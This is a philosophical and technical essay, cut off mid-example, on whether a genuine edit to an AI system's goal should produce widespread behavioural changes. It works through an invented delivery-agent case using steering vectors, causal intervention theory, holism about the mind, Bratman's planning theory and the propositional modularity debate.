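# Whether a genuine change of goal should produce widespread changes in behaviour

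## What it means to edit a goal

A goal edit is an outside intervention meant to change what a system pursues. Researchers edit neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, by altering the numbers inside them. Neuroscientists do something comparable when they change what an animal wants. These edits rarely change only one thing, and philosophers and engineers disagree about whether the extra changes are a sign that the edit changed a real goal or that it failed to.

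In an invented example, an AI delivery agent drives an electric van, chooses its own roads and charging stops, and writes to customers. Its makers edit it to care more about arriving today. In a direct test, they offer it a choice between delivering tonight at some extra cost and delivering tomorrow at no extra cost. It used to choose tomorrow and now chooses tonight, so the edit has worked on this test. Over the following week, the makers notice other changes. The agent takes different roads, skips a recharge it used to make, and writes shorter messages to customers. It also makes more arithmetic mistakes, for instance when adding up the parcels on board.

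All four are collateral changes, meaning changes that follow an edit but that its makers did not intend. The term implies nothing about their cause. Which of them are evidence for or against the claim that the makers edited a goal?

### Goals, beliefs and plans

A goal is a state that, together with beliefs, guides an agent's choices towards an outcome. A belief is a state that represents how things stand, for example that the ring road is clear after seven. A plan is the series of steps the agent settles on to reach the outcome. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that regular stretching helps, and adds stretching to her routine. Her new belief changes her behaviour while her goal stays the same. The paper describes this capacity of goals to combine with knowledge of the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed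 behaviour. Likewise, if the goal changes while the beliefs stay the same, the plan ought to change wherever it serves the new goal badly.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Recharging is an instrumental goal for the van because a flat battery would strand it, and the van has no reason to recharge once a charge stops being useful. Arriving today could be either kind of goal. If a customer writes that tomorrow would suit her just as well, an agent that wanted to arrive today only to please her should become willing to wait, while an agent with arrival today as a final goal should still try to arrive today. Two edits that look identical in the makers' direct test could therefore lead to different behaviour later.

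Whether AI systems have goals at all is contested. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of philosophical accounts of belief and desire allow language agents (systems that use a language model to act) to have both. One view, interpretationism, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Smolin and Wilder applied the belief part of this standard in an experiment, reported in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They asked language models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They used some of a model's answers to estimate its degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict its other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in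 the right order in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons.

That is good evidence that we can speak of beliefs, at least in decisions of this kind, but goals are harder to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an observer of animals can usually assume a few drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and use them to infer the animal's beliefs. With a language model, the observer is unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and several combinations may predict the same behaviour. The makers of the delivery agent face this problem because an agent that has come to believe every customer needs the parcel tonight may drive exactly like one that has come to care more about delivering tonight. If their change produced the first agent, they edited a belief rather than a goal.

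### Ways of making the edit

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The weights, which are numbers set during training, determine how each list is computed from the one before. An editor can change either the activations or the weights.

Steering alters the activations while the system runs. A steering vector is a direction that an editor adds to a network's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In a slightly simplified form, the rule in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) is

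h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one chosen layer and one position in the text, v is the steering vector (a list of the same length), α is a number that sets the strength, and h' is the altered list passed to the later layers. If h were only (2, 1) and v were (0, 1), an α of 3 would give (2, 4). A negative α shifts h in the opposite direction. Real lists contain thousands of numbers.

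Editors often find v with a difference in means, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a popular method. The delivery agent's makers would record activations on texts in which a driver insists on arriving today and on texts in which any day will do. They would then average each set of activations and subtract one average from the other. The result also includes any other differences between the two sets of texts, so if the insistent drivers also write curtly, v will contain some curtness.

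Plain steering also isn't limited to relevant moments. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add the vector at every position in both the prompt and the reply, so it is present both when the agent chooses a road and when it counts parcels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists a more selective version that switches the vector on only if the prompt resembles a chosen condition, and another that adjusts the vector's strength as the reply proceeds.

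Editors can also work out a correction and write it directly into the network's weights. The same list includes low-rank edits, which confine the correction to a small number of directions, and weight arithmetic, which derives it from copies of the network that someone has already fine-tuned. In fine-tuning, the makers show the network examples of the behaviour they want, or reward it for that behaviour, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the behaviour appears. The makers specify the outputs but have little control over which internal states change to produce them. Changes to the weights persist, unlike a steering vector, which has to be added each time the network runs.

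(They could, of course, just tell the agent to hurry. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counts prompting as one of three main strategies for adapting a language model, beside fine-tuning and control at run time. But an instruction reaches the agent as information, which it can set against everything else it knows. A goal edit goes around that channel.)

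Any of these methods can fail to shift even a simple choice. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) worked with an agent that could take either of two routes through a gridworld, a toy map made of squares. Existing steering methods could not control which route it took. The researchers succeeded by defining a temporary objective, using a few trial runs to compute which internal changes would serve it, and adding these changes up into a vector that they could later remove. This is close to the delivery case, but an agent can come to take the northern road more often without wanting anything new at the end of it, so controlling its route does not necessarily mean controlling its goal.

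### Interventions and fat hands

An intervention is an outside change to one variable, made to see what depends on it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but turning the needle by hand does not cause one. This intervention shows that the weather does not depend on the barometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an ideal intervention as "surgical", meaning that it changes the outcome, if at all, only through the variable that the experimenter set.

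Many real interventions fall short of this. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a clear nose helps people sleep, so she gives her patients an allergy pill that clears the nose but also sedates. The patients sleep better, but she has learned almost nothing about whether a clear nose helps. Her intervention was fat-handed, which means that it affected the outcome by a route other than the variable she meant to change. Eaton and Murphy, in *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, explain the image as a hand that "touches" many variables at once. They had in mind molecular biology experiments that use chemicals whose precise effects are unknown. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, define a fat-handed intervention more narrowly, as one that influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths. The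 narrower definition is the useful one here. If a pill cleared the nose and also turned the tongue blue, it would touch an extra variable, but the experiment would still be valid as long as blue tongues have no bearing on sleep.

The edit could have caused the agent to skip the recharge in the same two ways. It may have made arriving today matter more, so the agent reconsidered its plan and dropped the stop. Or it may have separately weakened whatever used to make the agent stop to recharge.

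The variable being edited may also combine several others. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine a treatment that brings total cholesterol to a medium level. Total cholesterol has a harmful component and a protective one, and a medium total can be mostly one or mostly the other. In their made-up figures, the chance of heart disease is 0.8 when the harmful component dominates and 0.1 when the protective one does, though the total is the same. "Caring more about arriving today" could easily be a variable of this kind. An edit might raise the weight on punctuality, or lower the weight on everything that competes with it, such as battery wear and tolls. Both edits would give the same result on the direct test, but their collateral changes would differ.

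*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats steering as a causal test. If pushing along a direction reliably changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the corresponding representation influences the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) limits what can be concluded from such a test, using the example of refusal, a model's declining of harmful requests. An editor who can induce refusal by changing activations at some place may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the mechanism of refusal is located there. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) adds that steering can push activations into a range that no ordinary input produces. A vector can therefore change behaviour without matching any state that the network uses when it isn't being steered. If a vector makes the delivery agent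 choose tonight, we need more evidence to conclude that the vector is its goal of arriving tonight, and the collateral changes are an obvious place to look for it.

### Three kinds of collateral change

A coherent change follows rationally from the new goal, given the agent's beliefs and its other goals. A structured side effect is orderly and predictable but does not follow rationally from the new goal. Nonspecific damage is a general loss of competence or order that the edit causes no matter what it targets. The changes in the agent's week can be sorted into these three categories only provisionally, because each classification depends on facts about the agent that its makers would still have to check.

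The agent's new choice of roads looks like a coherent change. If it believes that the ring road is faster but charges a toll, and it now cares more about arriving today, then it should pay the toll. The change would look incoherent if the agent's own estimates showed that the new roads were slower.

Skipping the recharge is probably also coherent, since charging takes time, but only if the agent expects the battery to last. If the agent expects the battery to run out ten miles short and drives past the charger anyway, it is not acting on a goal of arriving today.

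Shorter messages fit the description of a structured side effect, which has been observed in real models. Ong and colleagues steered three open-weight models towards one behaviour at a time and had a separate model score every reply on 67 behaviours. Each steered behaviour brought significant changes in roughly 22 to 33 others, and a single axis, running largely from elaborate to terse, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation among these changes. Disturbance alone did not cause them, since random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect. An edit for punctuality that happened to push towards the terse end of this axis would shorten the agent's messages whether or not brevity sped up deliveries. However, Ong and colleagues steered behaviours such as initiative and thoroughness, and goals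 may not work the same way. The van may also stand still while the agent writes, in which case shorter messages save time and serve punctuality, as the choice of roads does.

The arithmetic mistakes look like damage, because miscounting parcels does not help anyone arrive. Braun notes that steering at high strength can degrade a model's text, and Ong and colleagues had to find the range of strengths that left the text intact for each behaviour before they could measure anything else. The mistakes could instead occur because an agent short of time checks its sums less often. If so, they should disappear when there is no deadline.

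Damage to an agent's abilities does not show that its goal stayed the same, but it does make the other evidence harder to interpret. An agent that adds badly may switch to the ring road because it has miscalculated the distances, and developers who meant to change its goal will be tempted to take the new route as evidence that they succeeded.

The sorting matters because engineers usually count side effects against an edit. In model editing, the field that alters particular facts or behaviours in trained networks, a standard requirement is locality, meaning that an edit should leave everything unrelated to its target unchanged. How strict this is depends on what counts as unrelated. If charging stops do, the skipped recharge is a fault to remove. Holism about the mind, the view that a mental state is partly defined by its relations to many others, leads to a different judgement, because a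 goal that left the agent's choice of roads and charging stops unchanged would hardly be tied to its beliefs and plans. Makers who accept the strict reading may keep adjusting the edit until the agent picks tonight in the direct test and otherwise drives as before, but a holist would doubt that such an agent had acquired the goal.

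## The holist view: a real goal is tied to beliefs and plans

If an edit changes only the delivery agent's choice in the direct test, holists deny that it has given the agent a new goal.

1. What makes a state one goal and not another is what it does together with the agent's beliefs and other goals.
2. So if a goal changes while the beliefs stay the same, what the agent has reason to do changes wherever the goal bears on a choice.
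3. A goal like arriving today bears on many choices, and an agent that has goals acts on its reasons much of the time.
4. So an edit that alters one output and nothing else has not changed a goal like this.

The conclusion would be false without the third step. Someone could want only to ring a particular doorbell once, and a change in that want might show up in a single action. A stronger reason also doesn't always change the choice. An agent that takes the ring road because it is cheap will keep taking it when speed matters more, if it is also the fastest route. The claim that "nothing else" changed therefore has to cover situations the makers have not yet tried, and a week of unchanged driving on an easy route would prove little. A change of goal should bring other changes with it, but those changes don't prove that the goal changed, because a head injury can also cause them.

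### Why one habit is not a desire

The first step depends on a view of what desires are. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account on which a desire is marked by the role it plays with belief in producing action, not by any particular feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains why belief is needed. Accounts that define desire as a disposition to act usually say that a person wants something if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring it about. Janet, who wants a yellow mango, is disposed to go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. If the definition left out belief and required only a disposition to act so as to bring something about, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter.

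An edit that affected only the choice between tonight and tomorrow would have given the delivery agent something like an isolated habit rather than a new goal. The makers could check this by offering the same outcome by an unfamiliar route, such as a second van that happens to pass the customer's house this evening. The agent should hand over the parcel if it wants it to arrive tonight, but has no reason to if it has only learned to answer "tonight".

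Even a real desire can come to have more influence on one kind of action without becoming stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an adult who wants a child to do well and is readier to act on that desire when wide awake than when sleepy, though he cares about the child's welfare just as much at both times. Similarly, an edit might increase a desire's influence on the agent's answers in the direct test without strengthening the desire itself.

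According to cluster theories of desire, wanting something means having enough of a set of features, such as acting to get it, taking pleasure in the prospect, thinking it good and attending to reasons for it. Attention can affect a wide range of behaviour. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, so she notices people discussing the game and chances to learn more about it. Similarly, an agent that has come to care about arriving today might start looking up traffic reports, a behaviour its makers never thought to test. However, defenders of cluster theories rarely list all the features or settle how many are enough.

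### Davidson on attributing attitudes

In *Mental Events*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagines trying to define a man's belief that there is life on Mars without using any mental words. If the man makes the sound "yes" when asked whether there is, this shows that he believes it only if he understands English, made the sound on purpose and meant it as an answer. Every condition we add to repair the definition brings in another mental state. Davidson concludes that beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only as other attitudes modify them, "without limit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives an everyday example. Believing that it is raining makes people carry an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, remember where the umbrella is and think it will help. According to the same entry, this difficulty defeated the logical behaviourists, who hoped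 to translate all talk about minds into talk about behaviour.

Davidson also argues that we cannot assign beliefs to a person one at a time, because we make sense of each belief only as it fits with the others and with the person's preferences, intentions and hopes. The content of an attitude, in his words, "derives from its place in the pattern". He compares this with measuring length. If rod A is longer than rod B, and B is longer than C, then A must be longer than C. If someone measured the rods and found A longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, we might blame the test or decide that the rods were not rigid, but no set of lengths would fit the results. In the same way, if an agent preferred delivering tonight to tomorrow, tomorrow to Friday, and Friday to tonight, we could not work out how much it cared about being early.

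Davidson was trying to show that no strict laws connect mental events with physical ones, not to explain what happens when a goal is edited. Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, quotes him describing his holism as "mainly a logical constraint". The comparison with length is a good guide to what this implies for editing. We can give a rod a length only within a system that covers other rods too, yet anyone can saw an inch off one rod without altering the others. The shortened rod then compares differently with them. Likewise, the makers may be able to alter one goal without changing any belief or any other goal. The holist argument requires only that the altered goal now combine with those beliefs to favour different choices.

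### Decisions the agent has already made

Much of what an agent does in a week carries out earlier decisions, so a goal must also affect behaviour through those decisions. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Michael Bratman treats an intention as a distinct state with its own role, rather than as a mixture of desire and belief. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. His other plans rule out the afternoon limousine, because he is meeting an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only when choosing between those two.

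*Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Bratman regards three requirements as part of what plans are: people have to fill in the details of their plans in time, make their plans fit together and make them fit their beliefs. If the delivery agent "intended" to deliver tonight but never worked out a route and kept accepting jobs on the far side of town, there would be little reason to call its state an intention.

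In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. One component proposes means to the agent's ends. A filter then removes options that are incompatible with the agent's existing plans, unless they are of a kind the designers have marked for reconsideration, and a further process weighs the remaining options. In such a system, we could follow a new intention from component to component and see that how much it affects other plans depends on how detailed it is. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan just to buy the book, since a credit card would do. A trained neural network has no such labelled parts, so only experiments can show whether anything inside it performs these functions.

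Planning theory also gives a reason not to expect everything to change at once. Bratman argues that intentions resist reconsideration. Someone who has decided on the theatre and finds the tickets more expensive than expected may reasonably go in anyway, even if he would choose the piano concert if he reconsidered, because reconsidering takes time and may upset his other plans. Bratman accepts that a relevant change of desire can prompt reconsideration, but it would take just as much time and could be just as disruptive. An agent that booked a charging slot before the edit might therefore sensibly keep the booking and start skipping charges the next day. Makers who looked only at the first day would wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

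The spread of changes has another limit, which Beddor and Goldstein set out to explain in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*: intending an end rationally commits a person to the means but not to every consequence she foresees. An agent that takes a toll road to arrive tonight foresees that it will pay, but it should not start wanting to pay tolls. If the toll were lifted, it should be at least as willing to take the road.

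### Two versions of holism

Holists disagree about how a goal relates to the changes that come with it. In the rational-causal version, the goal is an inner state that causes those changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this works for instrumental desires. A rational person who wants one thing, and reasons that a second would make it more likely, comes to want the second too. Other things being equal, the new desire is stronger the more she wants the first thing and the more useful the second seems to her.

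The makers can check this against the agent's own estimates. Suppose it estimates that the ring road saves twenty minutes, skipping a recharge saves fifteen, and shorter messages save nothing because it writes while driving. An edit that raised the value of time should then affect its choice of road most, its recharging slightly less, and its messages not at all. If the messages get shorter anyway, something other than the new goal shortened them. And because the changes depend on the agent's beliefs, some of them should be easy to undo. Once it learns that the ring road is closed, it should stop choosing that road and look for another way to arrive today.

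In the constitutive version, having the goal consists in the wider pattern. Interpretationists, of whom the philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best known, hold this view because they treat a desire as a state of the whole organism, not as one inner state among others. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett compares an Earthling, who predicts events from what people believe and want, with a Martian, who charts the physical path of everything involved. Someone without the Earthling's method would find its success inexplicable. Dennett explains this success by saying that human affairs contain patterns that persist through physical variation, and that we describe these patterns when we speak of beliefs and desires. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a reason to speak this way about animals. Doing so groups together the many things an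 animal does because it wants food and thinks they will provide some, which a chemical explanation would fail to do.

Constitutive views can allow an agent to have a belief or goal to a greater or lesser degree. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* compares believing something with being hot-tempered. A hot-tempered person matches a stereotype, for example by flaring up at small provocations and cooling off slowly, and people match it more or less well. Similarly, an edited agent might match most, but not all, of the stereotype of caring about arriving today.

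The two versions differ on what to conclude when an edit causes few changes across an agent's behaviour. In the rational-causal version, the edit may have installed the goal but also damaged the agent's planning, so that the goal has little effect. The missing changes are evidence against a change of goal, but other evidence could outweigh them. In the constitutive version, an agent with only part of the pattern has the goal only to that extent, if at all.

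The two versions can also disagree when the change in behaviour is widespread. Suppose the makers adjust forty separate habits, one after another, until the agent always acts like one that cares about arriving today. On the rational-causal version, it has forty new habits but no new goal, because no single state produces them. An interpretationist would grant it the goal if the pattern carried over to situations nobody had adjusted. It probably wouldn't carry over to a new situation, such as the agent's first encounter with a ferry, so in practice the two sides would often agree that the agent has no new goal.

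Their disagreement matters most for fat-handed edits. In the rational-causal version, the makers can sensibly ask whether the edit caused the skipped recharge through the goal or by some other route. If skipping the recharge is part of having the goal, it is harder to say what that question means, though Markus Eronen argues that states we ascribe by interpretation can still be causes.

Davidson accepts part of each view. He thought that the pattern fixes what an attitude is about, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that he also took reasons to be causes. A person may have several reasons for an action but act on only one, and only causation determines which one that is. The delivery agent might have two reasons for taking the ring road, that it is faster and that its smooth surface protects fragile parcels. An observer who checked only whether the route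 fit the new goal could attribute it to the edit, even if the agent chose it to protect the parcels.

### Whether a goal can survive a change elsewhere

If an attitude's identity depends on its relations to all the others, then changing one attitude changes all the others. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, illustrates the worry with the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon". Suppose I accept it and later reject it. I now infer different things from it, so on a strict holism its meaning changes too, and what I now reject is not what I used to accept. This makes it hard to see how anyone could change their mind. Strict holism also makes it nearly impossible for two people to share a mental state. If your pains lead you to say "darn" and mine lead me to say "damn", our pains play different roles, and so do our desires to avoid pain and the beliefs that interact with those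 desires.

The worry is serious when applied to goals. The runner who learned that stretching prevents injuries would no longer have the same goal of avoiding injury. The makers could not claim that their edit changed the agent's concern for arriving today but this morning's traffic report did not, because the report would have changed it too. There would be no difference between editing a goal and editing a belief.

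One reply, which Block and Gilbert Harman have both defended, replaces "same" and "different" with degrees of similarity. Block compares this with degrees of belief. A dispatcher might be 95 per cent sure of each of twenty deliveries but, if they are independent, she should be only about 36 per cent sure that all twenty will arrive. If we could describe her only as believing or disbelieving, she would seem to contradict herself, because she believes that each delivery will arrive but disbelieves that all of them will. Using degrees of belief removes the apparent contradiction. Similarly, a traffic report might change a goal only slightly, while an edit changes it much more. But Block concedes that nobody has worked out what the dimensions of similarity are or how they combine, so the makers would have no way to measure how much a goal had changed.

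Two-factor theories divide content into an internal role, which is holistic, and a purely referential part, which is not. The goal of arriving today is the same before and after the traffic report in the sense that it concerns the same parcel, address and deadline. But these theories explain behaviour mainly through the internal role, where every change still makes a difference. This reply lets us speak of the same goal over time but does little to help predict what an edit will do.

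Holists can also accept the consequence. Block associates this response with Quine, Davidson and Putnam, who rejected the sharp distinction between changing one's beliefs and changing what one means. Someone who took the same view of goals would have to stop asking whether the makers altered what the agent wants or what it thinks. That is a serious drawback, because the holist argument was supposed to help decide whether a goal had changed.

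The most useful reply for editing comes from David Lewis, who observed that a state only has to fit most of a role. In Block's illustration, three inferences are closely linked to the word "if", and whatever satisfies at least two of them can count as its meaning. On this approach, the runner keeps her goal when she learns about stretching, because most of what the goal does stays the same. One risk is that more than one state will fit most of a role. The approach also gives no sharp point at which a goal stops being the same goal, but this problem is less serious. As Block remarks about a related argument, nobody can say exactly how much hair rules out baldness, but that doesn't mean everyone is bald.

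The editing argument doesn't depend on the strict doctrine. It requires only that a goal like arriving today combine with many beliefs and so affect many choices, which can be true even if the goal stays the same whichever swear word the agent prefers. Other defenders of holism have also wanted to restrict it. Malpas notes that he and Akeel Bilgrami, in books published at about the same time, both argued that holism needs a principle of "localism". But giving up the strict doctrine does weaken the holist's position. If a goal can stay the same while the beliefs around it change, this raises the question of whether it can also change while everything around it stays the same. That brings the holist closer to propositional modularity, the thesis that a single belief or desire can be gained or lost on its own.

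### Convenient beliefs

Holists can still state general laws of psychology. Block's simple example is that anyone who wants a goal and believes that it requires an action will try to perform that action. This can hold even if no two people have exactly the same goal. But the law doesn't specify which goals and beliefs a given agent has, so critics of holism can object that it fits almost any behaviour. If the agent drives past a charger when its battery will run out ten miles short, perhaps it believes that the gauge reads low. If it takes slower roads, perhaps it expects an accident on the ring road. If it miscounts the parcels, perhaps it thinks that counting wastes time. A holist who is free to choose the agent's beliefs can describe any side effect, even outright damage, as a coherent change, so coherence is no longer evidence of a new goal.

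Davidson's account is open to this charge. He writes that an interpreter must be ready to adjust the theory of a person's attitudes as evidence accumulates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* quotes his comparison of laws about falling bodies with the truism that a man who wants an acorn omelette will generally eat one if he can and no other desire overrides. We can tell in advance whether the law's condition holds for a falling body, but we can't tell in advance whether the truism's condition holds for the man, and whether he eats the omelette is part of our evidence that he wanted it.

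Davidson also held that more than one interpretation will always fit a person's behaviour equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he thought this was as harmless as being able to give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It is more of a problem for the makers of the delivery agent, who want to know whether they changed its goal or its beliefs about customers.

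The charge can be partly answered, because a belief invented to explain one action has consequences for others. If the agent thinks that the gauge reads low, it should also set out on longer trips with a low battery when there is no deadline, and give a higher figure than the gauge when asked about its range. Davidson wanted an interpretation to make sense of the whole, and argued that too much confusion "leaves nothing to be confused about". The attempt to find beliefs and desires in a system can therefore fail. But these constraints only matter if somebody checks them. Otherwise, a person explaining last week's driving logs can keep adding beliefs to fit the record.

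A better reply is to fix the predictions before the edit. The makers would estimate what the agent believes about roads, batteries and time, much as Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to predict others. They would then write down which choices the new goal should change, in which direction, and which it should leave alone. After the edit, they could attribute another belief to the agent only if they had separate evidence for it. If the agent estimated that it would run out of power and still drove past the charger, that would count against the claim that it wanted to arrive today.

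This reply creates two problems for the holist. Davidson argued that interpretation requires adjustments, which we rule out if we commit to one scheme before seeing the evidence. A holist who fixes predictions in advance can't make those adjustments during the test. The makers must also work from a finite list of beliefs, although Davidson thought that the influence of other attitudes had no limit. Some real changes of goal will therefore fail the test. For example, an agent whose goal has really changed might avoid the ring road because a customer once told it that the toll doubles after six, a belief that nobody listed.

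The predictions will also be rough. Davidson denied that there are strict laws of the mind, but he allowed that rough generalisations can give good reason to expect further cases to follow the same pattern. A single failed prediction therefore cannot show that the goal stayed the same. The makers need to check many choices and decide beforehand how many failed predictions they will tolerate.

This problem is worst for interpretationists. An edit may change beliefs as well as goals, so the makers would want to measure the beliefs again afterwards. If beliefs are inner states, as in the rational-causal version, the makers should in principle be able to measure them separately from the goal. But an interpretationist attributes both beliefs and goals on the basis of the same behaviour, and after the edit the explanation of that behaviour is in dispute.

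## The opposing view: a real goal can change on its own

People often talk as if one desire could come or go by itself. A man who loses interest in learning the cello doesn't have to change his views on tax or forget where he parked. If goals work like this, the makers of the delivery agent should be able to make it care more about arriving today without altering its beliefs or anything else it cares about. Its behaviour would still change in ways that serve the goal, such as taking faster roads. But if it also started making arithmetic mistakes, that would be evidence that the edit had changed more than the goal, and many such unrelated changes might suggest that the agent had no separate goal to edit.

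### One desire at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that everyday psychology treats beliefs and desires as separate states. They call this assumption propositional modularity, and it has three conditions. The first is that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one without changing the rest. The second is that each has a meaning, and its effects depend on that meaning. The third is that each can cause behaviour or further beliefs and desires.

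In one of their examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. In another, Alice has two reasons for going to her office: to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. On both the everyday view and Davidson's, there is a fact about which reason made her go, so each desire must be able to cause her action while the other, though present, plays no part.

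Ramsey and colleagues agree with holists that nobody could believe the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing about keys and refrigerators. Once someone tells Henry where the keys are, he may well conclude that they aren't in his jacket, but he may also fail to. A person can even believe for years that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. On this view, a change in one attitude often spreads to others, but it can be real even if it doesn't.

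They then described a kind of network that would break these conditions, and trained a small example, Network A, to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. Sixteen input units received each sentence as a string of ones and zeros, four hidden units processed it, and one output unit gave the answer. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. There were too few hidden units for each sentence to have its own, so each weight helped to store many sentences, and each answer depended on many weights. They argued that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's stored information that dogs have fur caused a particular answer.

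Network B learned the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the extra sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They said the argument extends to desires. They took no position on whether human memory does work like this, and they set aside the possibility that such a network is only the hardware on which a more orderly mind runs.

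Someone who believes goals are modular has reason to doubt that an edit changed a goal if its effects are too wide, whereas a holist doubts it if they are too narrow. If an edit for punctuality also changes the agent's arithmetic, the makers may have altered weights that serve many purposes, and perhaps no part of the agent was ever its goal of arriving today.

Only some wide effects support this conclusion. The switch to the ring road doesn't, since a separate goal would produce it too. Even the bad arithmetic is weak evidence, because a fat-handed edit can disturb two separate states. The comparison of the two networks is also limited, because Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B separately instead of editing Network A, so they didn't measure how much changing one sentence would have disturbed the others. Both networks also judged the original sixteen sentences correctly, despite their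 different weights.

### A separate goal without a separate place

That last fact suggests a reply, which Frances Egan develops in detail in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995). Ramsey and colleagues argue that because no distinct part of the network stores a given belief, the belief causes nothing. This follows only if a cause must have its own distinct part, and Egan thinks other sciences show that it need not. Molecular geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a single item with its own effect on the body. Its chemical structures may not form a unit that biochemists have any reason to recognise, but the gene still causes the disease. Egan also cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

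The makers therefore can't tell much about whether an edit changed only one goal by counting the weights it altered. An edit could alter a million weights and change only the agent's concern for arriving today, while an edit to a few weights could change far more.

Egan also doubts that beliefs ever come strictly one at a time. In her version of the Henry story, Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, so he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Goals probably come in small clusters too. An agent that starts wanting to deliver by six will usually also want to deliver before midnight, and no sensible test would count the second goal as a side effect.

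She keeps one condition that goes beyond behaviour, which is that the behaviour must come from the agent's own beliefs and desires. If Martian scientists moved a robot's limbs and speech organs by remote control, the robot might behave just like a person but would not meet this condition. A goal edit can meet it, since an agent with a new goal still works out for itself what to do. An edit that only forced the word "tonight" into the agent's answers would be much closer to the Martians' remote control.

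In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan denies that everyday psychology has any theory of the mind's inner design, and argues that propositional modularity faces a dilemma. On a weak reading, it requires only that something in the head makes our talk of beliefs and desires correct, and discoveries about networks are unlikely to refute that. On a strong reading, it requires inner parts that match the parts of our sentences about the mind. Discoveries about networks could refute that, but ordinary people never believed it. We can say that David thinks the sand is hot, whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, without any opinion about how he stores the thought. Bogdan thinks we treat one another as problem solvers without assuming any particular mechanism.

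Stich later gave up part of the argument. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he writes that even if everyday psychology makes many false claims about beliefs, it doesn't follow that beliefs don't exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets existed. He still defends one point against Andy Clark, who had proposed that a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. Clark's test fails when the person has a second belief that would have caused the same action.

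These replies make it hard to argue that a network has no goals just because it is tangled. Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that a network like theirs might contain a hidden code with a separate item for each sentence, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their case. A direction in activation space that reliably changed one goal without changing the others would be a candidate for such an item.

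### Ends and beliefs

Another argument for narrow edits does not depend on where the mind keeps its goals. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that reason tells us how to get what we want but cannot by itself tell us what to want. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Followers of Hume usually add that final goals are logically independent of beliefs and of one another. Whatever a person believes about traffic, she could consistently want the parcel to arrive today, want it to arrive tomorrow or not care. An edit that gave her a new final goal should therefore change the means she chooses and leave her beliefs and other final goals as they were.

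Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, has this separation built in. It computes the value of an option by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how much the agent values it and adding up the results. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of arriving today by the ring road, which has a £4 toll, and a 60 per cent chance by the free back roads. If arriving today is worth v pounds to it, the two options are worth

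ring road: 0.9v − 4
back roads: 0.6v

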